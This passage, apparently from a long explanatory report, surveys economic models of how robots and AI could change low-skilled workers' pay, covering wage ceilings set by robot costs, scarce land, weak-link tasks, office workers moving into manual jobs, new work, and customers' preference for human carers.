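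Under these assumptions the average real wage rises, but low-skilled workers can still lose. In the example, skilled workers might go from $35 to $50 and low-skilled workers from $25 to $15, again totalling $65. Caselli and Manning prove that at least one group of workers must gain even if investment goods become more expensive, but they accept that most workers could lose and that some might find no work at any wage. Everyone gains if people can freely choose their occupation, which is more realistic for someone leaving school than for a 50-year-old cleaner. With free choice, a fall in cleaners' pay would send people into other work until the usual pay gap returned.

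The two models therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Berg and colleagues also find that average wages eventually rise in most versions of their model, including the one in which low-skilled pay collapses. The two models differ mainly over the supply of capital. Caselli and Manning compare the economy before and after all the new capital is in place. In the years between, capital is scarce and earns a high return, and wages in the simulations are low. Surprisingly, this implies that workers in this situation suffer from too little investment, not too much, as the Bank of England's *The Labour Market Impact* points out.

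If robots are perfect substitutes for all workers, the return on capital may never come back down. In that version of Berg and colleagues' model, the economy keeps growing as firms add robots and buildings, and savers keep earning a high return, but wages permanently fall by 13.4 per cent. Caselli and Manning acknowledge that their method doesn't suit this case, because their proof assumes that labour is scarce, and it isn't scarce if firms can build robots to do the same work.

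### If machines could do every kind of work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines that case by assuming that computers will eventually be able to do all valuable work, given enough computing power (compute), and that the supply of compute will keep growing. Compute here also includes the energy and the control of machinery needed for physical work. As in the task-based model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task.

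In the long run, a worker's pay approaches the value of the compute needed to replace them in the task where replacing them takes the most compute. This is the same wage ceiling as before, with compute in place of the machine. If replacing a cleaner for an hour takes 10 units of compute, and each unit could produce 50 cents' worth of goods elsewhere, the cleaner earns $5 an hour. Pay doesn't fall to zero, because compute used to clean a room can't be used for anything else at the same time.

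Labour's share of income does fall towards zero. Suppose an economy has a million workers and a million machines, and each machine does one worker's work and earns the same as a worker. The workers get half of all income. With 99 million machines they get 1 per cent, even if their wage hasn't changed. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54, vastly more than all human brains together.

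Some work may stay with people, but it won't necessarily pay well. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, without which the economy can still grow. Hospitality might be supplementary. If hotels keep human receptionists, it is because so many people want the job that they earn less than a machine would cost. The cost of the machine therefore limits receptionists' pay even when no machine does their work.

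Restrepo proves that average wages still end up higher than before. If a small group of workers with the usual mix of skills lived without the new machines, together they would produce what they used to earn. A competitive economy already puts everyone where they add most to output, so moving this group out of it can't increase total output. The group must therefore earn at least as much in the economy with the new machines as it would produce on its own. As in Caselli and Manning's result, this is an average, and the cleaners in the group may earn less than before.

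The effect on wages also depends on whether cost or ability is holding robots back. If robots can already do a task but are too expensive, employers adopt them only when their cost has fallen to the wage, so pay moves gradually and total wages rise throughout. If robots are already cheap but can't yet do all of a group's tasks, pay drops suddenly when they can do the last one. In the hotel example, with robots at $1 an hour, pay would fall from $34.40 to $1 as soon as they could make beds. Anthropic's estimate that robots can do 34 per cent of all work, but only 0.3 per cent cheaply, suggests that cost is the main obstacle at the moment, so pay for the tasks robots can already do is more likely to change gradually.

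Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that Restrepo compares full automation with the wrong starting point. The proof shows that workers as a group do better under full automation than they would with no computers. Today's workers already have computers and other machines, which do some tasks and raise the value of the rest, so these workers may have more to lose. The cleaners who earn $34.40 because robots do their scrubbing would be worse off after full automation, whatever they earned before there were robots.

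Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will grow as fast as Restrepo assumes. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance slowed from 52 per cent around the year 2000 to 4 per cent by 2018. Better algorithms have made up for much of this slowdown. For language models, they were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware. But algorithms can't do the same for a robot's motors and joints, so the wage ceiling may fall more slowly for manual work than for office work.

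### Materials, energy and land

A robot needs a body and electricity as well as compute, and the cost of these keeps the wage ceiling up. Suppose an hour's worth of robot cleaning costs $10, with $4 for computing and software and $6 for the machine, its upkeep and its power. Even if the AI became free, the ceiling would fall only to $6. If a rush to build robots made motors and rare metals scarce and doubled that $6, the ceiling would rise to $16 with the AI at its original price. Caselli and Manning point out that the gains from new technology could go to the owners of a rare earth needed to build robots instead of to workers, but such a shortage would also make robots weaker competitors for cleaners' jobs.

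Workers fare worse when land is scarce, because people and robots both need it. Suppose 100 people farm a valley and grow 100 tonnes of grain a year. Workers receive 80% of the grain and landowners 20%, however much labour goes into the land. Then 300 robots arrive, each doing the same work as one person.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 100 tonnes | 303 tonnes |
| Landowners | 20 | 61 |
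| Robot owners | 0 | 182 |
| Workers, in total | 80 | 61 |
| Each worker | 0.80 | 0.61 |

If robots quadruple the labour in a farming valley while the amount of land stays the same, the harvest and landowners' income both triple. Nobody loses a job, but each worker's pay falls by 24 per cent because an extra worker now adds less to the harvest. If robots cost less to run than the new wage of 0.61 tonnes a year, their owners will bring in more of them, and pay will keep falling until it reaches the robots' cost. If demand for space for robots, data centres and warehouses also raises rents in the towns where workers live, real wages fall further.

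Restrepo accepts that the proof about average wages doesn't hold if other inputs are scarce, since the group without machines would have to compete with everyone else for land. The combined income of workers and owners of scarce inputs must still rise, and in the valley it goes from 100 tonnes to 121. That helps a worker who owns land, but not one who rents a room. Restrepo also expects AI to increase the supply of land and energy. This is plausible for energy, since robots could build power stations, and for some land, since they could put up taller buildings or make poor soil usable, but they can't make more land in the middle of a city. Thompson and colleagues conclude that AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour for Restrepo's results to hold fully. None of these models measures how large the effect would be, and it would be small if land remained a minor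 share of costs.

### Tasks that hold everything else back

The hotel cleaners did well out of scrubbing robots because no room was finished until someone had made the beds. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that the whole economy works like this. They call the tasks that hold back output weak links, and they put the elasticity of substitution between tasks, λ, at 0.3. If machines do some tasks for free and those tasks used to account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

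(1/(1 − s))^(λ/(1 − λ))

When λ is 0.3, free and unlimited machine labour in a third of the economy would raise GDP by less than a fifth. It would raise GDP by 50 per cent when λ is 0.5, and more than triple it when λ is 0.75. If manual work made up a fifth of GDP, robots that did all of it for free would add only about 10 per cent to GDP when λ is 0.3. These figures assume that displaced workers stay idle. Output would rise by more if they moved into the remaining tasks, but they would then compete with the people already doing them.

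Jones and Tonetti support the low value of λ with the share of American business income that goes to computers, which peaked at about 4.3 per cent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3 per cent, despite an enormous increase in computing power. Each unit of compute became worth less as compute became more plentiful. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, nearly all income goes to compute in the long run. Both could be right about different periods, because computers' share of income falls as they get better at the same tasks but rises when they take over new ones.

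In Jones and Tonetti's model, the way income is eventually split between capital and labour depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. Capital's share eventually falls to zero if machines can never do some of them, and rises to 100 per cent if machines can do them all. If the share of tasks that people do keeps shrinking but never quite reaches zero, capital's share can stay at about 36 per cent. When machines improve as they have across American business since 1950, economic growth is almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years. Incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

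In the March 2026 draft, automation is much faster if machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, and growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), puts the fastest scenario at 13 per cent by 2040 but expects at least 30 per cent, because automation may come earlier than Jones allows for. The historical estimates are fragile, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the gap they find between how fast machines and people improve could almost disappear.

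Weak links keep labour as a whole valuable, but the model has only one kind of worker, so it doesn't show whether low-skilled labour stays valuable too. The gains go to whoever can do the tasks that machines can't. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such tasks include negotiating a business deal, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If most of these tasks are like caring for the patient, many low-skilled workers could do them and would share in the gains. If most are like negotiating the deal, the economy would resemble Berg and colleagues' version in which skilled workers are scarce and low-skilled pay falls.

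### What would settle the question

The models disagree about quantities that economists can measure, at least in principle.

| What to measure | Low-skilled pay is likely to fall if | Low-skilled pay is likely to hold up or rise if |
|---|---|---|
| Robots' cost relative to the cost of living, in the manual task they do worst | It drops below today's real wage | It stays well above today's real wage |
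| Demand for people in manual tasks that robots can't do | It grows more slowly than the number of people who need the work | It grows faster |
| Elasticity of substitution between robots and low-skilled workers (σ2) | It is above roughly 1 to 2 | It is lower |
| Return on capital | It stays high for decades | It soon returns to its old level |
| Share of income that goes to land and other scarce inputs that people also need | It rises sharply | It stays small |

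Statistical agencies already publish interest rates, rents and prices, though these change for many reasons besides robots. The elasticity is harder to measure, because that requires a fall in robot prices unrelated to demand for workers. The Japanese research by Adachi and colleagues comes close to meeting this requirement. Its estimates imply that when robots became 1 per cent cheaper, the number of robots per worker rose by about 1.1 per cent. If wages stayed the same, the elasticity was about 1.1, close to the level at which low-skilled pay starts to fall permanently in Berg and colleagues' model. But that figure covers everyone in an industry, including managers and engineers whom the robots could not replace, so the elasticity was probably higher for people whose tasks the robots could do. The figure is also for robot arms in factories, and a robot that can do more of a worker's tasks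 should be a closer substitute, which would push the elasticity further above the threshold.

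## Where displaced manual workers could go when AI also does office work

Pay for manual work depends on how many people seek it as well as on what robots can do. Earlier machines usually disrupted one kind of work at a time, so people could move into another, as they did from farms to factories and later into service jobs. AI could disrupt both office and manual work within the same few decades. Anthropic estimates that robots and language models together could do about 80 per cent of job tasks. The effect on low-skilled workers depends heavily on which kind of work AI disrupts first.

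### Cheap thinking and scarce hands

AI software is getting cheaper much faster than robots are. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025), a Brookings Institution paper, reports that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months. The price of the average industrial robot took 30 years to fall from more than $100,000 to about $20,000.

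They divide the economy into intelligence tasks, such as bookkeeping, which people could do remotely, and physical tasks, which someone must do in person. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, so physical work is a wider category than low-skilled work.

The two kinds of task need each other. Suppose a plumber takes half an hour to work out what is wrong with a boiler and an hour to mend it, and so mends four boilers in a six-hour day. If AI made the diagnosis instant and free, the plumber could mend six. No further improvement in the AI would get a seventh boiler mended. Kording and Marinescu call this limit intelligence saturation, and they write it as

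Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is total output, P is what physical tasks produce, I is what intelligence tasks produce, τ is the weight on physical tasks, and 1/(1 − ρ) is the elasticity of substitution between the two. They set the elasticity at 0.6, an estimate borrowed from research on capital and labour in American manufacturing, because nobody has measured this one directly. At any value below 1, physical output puts a ceiling on total output.

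That ceiling may still be high. If physical tasks initially make up 30 per cent of costs, unlimited free intelligence would multiply output about sixfold at an elasticity of 0.6, but would raise it by only about 70 per cent at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer for tasks in general.

Cheap AI raises wages by making manual work more valuable, because the thinking that goes with that work becomes plentiful. But it also lowers wages by pushing people out of intelligence tasks and into physical ones, where they compete with the people already there. In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, the first effect is stronger at the start and the second is stronger later. Their equations and baseline numbers imply that the wage peaks about a third above its starting level, when AI does roughly 30 per cent of intelligence tasks. By the time AI does all of them, the wage has fallen to about 7 per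 cent above its starting level.

They chose two of the baseline numbers to produce this rise and fall, so it illustrates a possibility and is not a forecast. The simulation also holds the amounts of AI and physical equipment fixed. When they let AI capital double every two years, or every six months, the wage no longer fell. With twice as much physical equipment, the wage ends about 32 per cent above its starting level, instead of 7 per cent.

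All of this assumes that robots improve slowly. If companies instead added one robot for each worker once AI did every intelligence task, and each robot did physical work exactly as a person would, the wage in these equations would drop by about 63 per cent, to well below its level before AI. That figure assumes that the stock of buildings and other equipment stays the same. Firms would respond by adding buildings and equipment, which would reverse some of the loss. But the scarcity of physical labour had kept the wage up, and the robots would end that scarcity when workers had no office work to go back to.

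*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) describes a similar turning point for an economy in which machines take over tasks of every kind. In one example, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour. Once machines can do more than ten elevenths of all tasks, too few tasks remain to occupy everyone, so some people have to do work that machines can also do, and they earn no more than a machine would. Total wages rise with automation at first but start to fall before automation reaches that point.

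### When AI reaches office work first

Kording and Marinescu's model assumes that everyone can switch freely between the two kinds of work, so it has a single wage and can't show whether cleaners gain while clerks lose. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, treats the two groups separately. Jobs it calls cognitive, which are management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62.4 per cent of American workers. The rest are in jobs such as cleaning, cooking, driving, building, factory work and care assistance. In its scenarios, AI takes over tasks only in the cognitive jobs.

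The table compares each of three scenarios for 2030, none of which is assigned a probability, with an economy without AI. In that economy, labour's share of income would be 60 per cent and unemployment among cognitive workers would be 2.9 per cent.

| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
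| Pay in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in all other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Manual workers gain in all three scenarios, and they gain most when AI does the most damage to office work. In the extreme scenario, though, workers as a whole earn almost the same as they would have without AI, because total pay in manual jobs rises by about as much as total pay in office jobs falls. The owners of capital receive nearly all the extra output, and their income is 81 per cent higher.

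The result for manual workers depends on the model's assumptions. The model includes no advances in robotics, which Korinek and colleagues give as the main reason for stopping at 2030. It also treats the second group as one kind of worker, so the 33.6 per cent is an average over electricians and dishwashers, whose prospects may differ greatly. Finally, it assumes that firms can add capital fairly easily. If they can't, average wages in the extreme scenario are 9.2 per cent lower than without AI instead of 9.7 per cent higher.

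Some people in the AI industry expect something close to the extreme scenario. Dario Amodei, quoted in a Carnegie Endowment (2026) report, thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

### Office workers looking for manual jobs

Cognitive workers far outnumber manual workers, so each 1 per cent of them who switch adds about 1.7 per cent to the number of people in other jobs.

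It is hard to predict how many displaced cognitive workers would switch to manual work. Korinek and colleagues report that, among unemployed Americans who found work between 2010 and 2019, 19 per cent of those from cognitive jobs moved to manual ones. The share was 28 per cent for sales and office workers but only 10 per cent for managers and professionals, so the competition would come mainly from clerks and shop staff. They would probably look for work that takes little training, such as driving, kitchen work or care, because they couldn't quickly retrain for a trade such as electrical work. This added competition is the ripple effect from the task-based model, and it would fall most heavily on low-skilled workers.

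The scenarios give a rough idea of how much displaced office workers could hold down manual pay. In the extreme scenario, if office pay adjusts immediately, it falls by 42 per cent, most office workers keep their jobs, and manual pay rises by 70 per cent. If office pay hardly adjusts, employers dismiss many more office workers, more of them look for manual work, and manual pay rises by only 21 per cent. In these calculations, the newcomers reduce the gain but don't turn it into a loss. In Kording and Marinescu's model, manual pay can fall, because in the later stages AI pushes nearly everyone into physical work.

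Early data showed little sign of office workers moving into manual jobs. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted. Kording and Marinescu cite a 2025 study by Hampole and colleagues, whose estimates imply that jobs such as preparing and serving food made up a slightly smaller share of employment, because firms that didn't use AI grew more slowly. In Kording and Marinescu's model, AI can lower wages only if the share of people in physical work rises, so by that test it had not yet begun to do so. However, this evidence is indirect and predates the most capable AI models. The American household survey that recorded job changes in 2010–19 would be a better source for checking whether former clerks have moved into warehouse work.

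### New kinds of work

If both offices and workshops need fewer people, some of those displaced may find kinds of work that do not exist yet. This has happened on a large scale before. An early version of *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2022) estimated that 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

The estimate comes from the Census Bureau's index of about 30,000 job titles. If an occupation has 200 titles and 10 of them are new, the method counts 5 per cent of its workers as doing new work. That assumes a new title has as many workers as an old one. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, checked this by reading what people wrote on their survey forms. They found that 18.3 per cent of workers in 2011–23 had titles introduced since 1970, whereas the older method gives about a third. The 60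 per cent figure is therefore probably too high as well, though titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had longer to attract workers.

Low-skilled workers got some of the new work, but the jobs have become worse. Around 1950, factory and clerical jobs made up more than 40 per cent of new work for people with less than four years of college. They now make up less than 25 per cent, and health and personal services have overtaken them. People with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in new work than those who stopped at high school, even within the same occupation, industry and county.

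New work also pays only slightly more than older work in the fields where low-skilled workers are most likely to find it. With the same comparisons, new job titles linked to new technology, such as wind turbine erector, pay about 4 per cent more than older jobs. Other new titles pay about 1 per cent more, and these make up most new work in cleaning, personal services and health services.

Robots may not bring new jobs with them either. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in the published version of *New Frontiers*, matched American patents to occupations. Some patents covered inventions that improve what an occupation produces, such as a method for strengthening fingernails, and others covered inventions that do the occupation's work, such as a machine for processing mail. Only the first kind led to new job titles, and the second reduced employment. New low-paid service jobs came largely from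 changes in the population, including its age. On this evidence, a robot that scrubs floors creates no new work for floor cleaners, and new jobs for them would have to come from older or richer customers wanting more services.

People used to be the first to do new tasks, because setting up a machine for them was slow and expensive. When "fingernail technician" entered the census index in 2000, nobody had a machine ready to do the job. If a general-purpose robot can learn a new task from a few days of demonstrations, as Almond's did with smoothing metal parts, people's head start could shrink from decades to months. Robots are far from doing this reliably for delicate work on a moving hand. But new tasks have already become scarcer relative to automated ones. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure, which Korinek and colleagues use to set their scenarios, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated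 ones from 1947 to 1987, but there were about half as many from 1987 to 2017.

### When a robot takes part of a job

People can also keep their present jobs if robots take over only some of the tasks. For wages not to fall, each remaining task has to be worth more as the number of tasks that need a person shrinks. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) states that, across a whole economy, labour income stays the same if the share of tasks that need people halves while the value of human work in each one doubles. Labour income collapses only if these tasks disappear faster than the value of human work in the remaining ones rises.

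One reason the value could rise is that a worker can concentrate on the remaining tasks. This idea comes from the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the theory is named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When every step has to go right, the qualities of the steps multiply, so one bad step ruins the rest. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, applies this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks.

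Suppose a care assistant splits six hours equally between laundry, meals and bathing residents. The quality of each task is the hours spent on it divided by four, and the value of the care is the product of the three qualities. Two hours on each task gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. If a machine then does the laundry equally well, the assistant can spend three hours on each of the other tasks, and the value more than doubles to 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.28. Even a machine that does the laundry worse, at a quality of 0.3, would raise the value to 0.17. The assistant would therefore be worth more to the nursing home, even though an exposure score would rate the job as one-third automatable.

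This protection has weak points for low-skilled workers. As with pipe-laying, pay may not rise if many people can do the remaining work. Gans and Goldfarb also find that automation may be profitable only if firms automate several tasks together. A job could then look safe for years and disappear within a few months, even if machines improve steadily.

Robots may also take over tasks that people do better. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026), production is a series of steps, and handing work between a person and an AI system adds to the cost. Suppose a robot in a shop unloads boxes and fills shelves, and a person opens the boxes in between. Opening a box costs 50 cents if the person does it and 80 cents if the robot does, but passing the box to the person and back adds 40 cents. The shop therefore saves 10 cents a box by having the robot do all three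 steps, even though the person opens boxes for less. Demirer and colleagues find the same pattern in existing uses of AI, which is more likely to do a step when it also does the steps on either side.

Employers can also change which tasks make up a job. A hotel cleaner both scrubs and makes beds, but if robots did the scrubbing, an agency could send one person round four hotels to make beds all day. According to *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, automation tends to split a job when the machine connects to the surrounding work in standard ways. It can widen the job when running the machine takes knowledge that only the worker has, such as which care-home resident is afraid of water.

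### Expert tasks and simple tasks

A robot that takes over the easy part of a job affects pay differently from one that takes over the hard part. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare two kinds of American clerk after computers automated part of their work. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost the more expert tasks, such as calculating prices, and kept counting, weighing and stocking.

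| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Accounting clerks, typical real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks, number | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Inventory clerks, typical real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Pay and employment moved in opposite directions for both accounting clerks and inventory workers. Accounting clerks came to need more expertise on average, so fewer people qualified, and those who did earned more. Inventory work became simple enough for almost anyone to do, so more people entered it and pay fell.

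Autor and Thompson found the same relationship across 303 occupations. They measured expertise by comparing job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and looking for uncommon words specific to a field, assuming that tasks described in such words usually take training. Separately, occupations that lost tasks shrank, but the loss of tasks did not lower their pay.

Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for what happened to the accounting clerks, which is that faster clerks met all the demand for bookkeeping. Their theory also assumes that each worker does all the tasks that remain in the job, which would no longer hold if employers divided tasks among jobs differently.

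For manual work, the theory implies a trade-off between how many people can do a job and how much it pays. If AI drove the excavator, the people left on the site would clear stones and keep passers-by away. They would not earn the driver's higher wage, but a labourer with no licence could do the work. If a robot took over a care assistant's laundry and carrying, the remaining work with confused or frightened patients would require more training. Pay would probably rise, and some of today's assistants might no longer qualify.

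The second kind of change poses an additional risk to low-skilled workers. Autor and Thompson assume that effectively every adult can do generic tasks, such as packing light items into boxes or greeting customers, but note that these tasks are still at the edge of what machines can do. Packing is already one of the few occupations in which robots compete on cost. As robots take over more generic tasks, average pay in the remaining jobs could rise while the people with the least training have fewer jobs to apply for.

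### Customers who want a person

Some buyers would refuse a robot even if it worked perfectly. The economist Alex Imas expects people to spend more on what he calls the relational sector as AI makes other things cheap. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* lists some of his examples, including nurses, teachers, personal chefs, childcare workers and hospitality workers.

Childcare and hospitality are the low-paid jobs on that list. The preference is plausible in both, as it is in elder care, hairdressing and bar work, but much less so for dishwashers, hotel cleaners, packers and night-shift office cleaners, whom customers rarely meet. Many people displaced by robots would come from the second group. Some would be good at caring for children or waiting on tables, but so would many former receptionists and shop assistants.

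The evidence is thin and mostly indirect. Hale reports that people are reluctant to be cared for by a robot, but that doesn't show how much extra they would pay for a human carer. Kording and Marinescu cite research finding that American school districts that taught online during the Covid-19 lockdowns had significantly worse results, which suggests that having a person in the room is worth something. But that research compared classroom teaching with online teaching, and a robot could also be in the room.

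Some families who prefer a human carer may not be able to afford one. If a human carer costs $25 an hour and a competent robot $8, a family that needs 40 hours of care a week would pay $680 more each week for the person. Richer households would pay the difference, but public programmes, which buy much of the care for poorer people, might not. A preference for human workers also protects jobs only while enough customers share it, and supermarket shoppers have largely accepted self-service checkouts.

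### AI that helps people without training

AI could also raise the pay of low-skilled workers directly, by letting them do skilled work. An AI system might use a labourer's camera to identify a fault in a boiler, then explain through an earpiece how to replace the valve. In Autor and Thompson's terms, the AI would remove the expert part of plumbing and open the trade to people without training. Trained plumbers would earn less, while the labourer would earn more than before.

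Trials of AI assistance have found large gains in work such as writing, programming and customer support, with Kording and Marinescu listing results between 15 and 56 per cent. Gains across whole workforces are far smaller. In Denmark, a study based on administrative records found that workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time and adoption had no effect on employment. In a representative American survey from late 2024, users reported saving 5.4 per cent of their time, or 1.4 per cent when averaged across all workers.

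The Danish and American studies are the better guide to the economy as a whole, but they provide little evidence about the labourer with the earpiece. They cover older and weaker AI models, and the American savings are self-reported. Both also measure how much faster people did jobs they already had, not whether someone without training can do a skilled manual job safely. Licensing rules and insurers will also affect who can do such work. Usage data for two AI assistants, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, show that people use them less, and that they are less applicable, in physical occupations such as transport, food preparation and healthcare support.

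The same help would be available to everyone else. A former bank clerk with steady hands could follow the instructions as well as a former packer could, so people from both groups might enter the trades and push wages below their current level. The opportunity also lasts only while the work needs human hands, and an AI system that can see the valve, name the fault and describe each movement already has much of what it would need to direct a robot.
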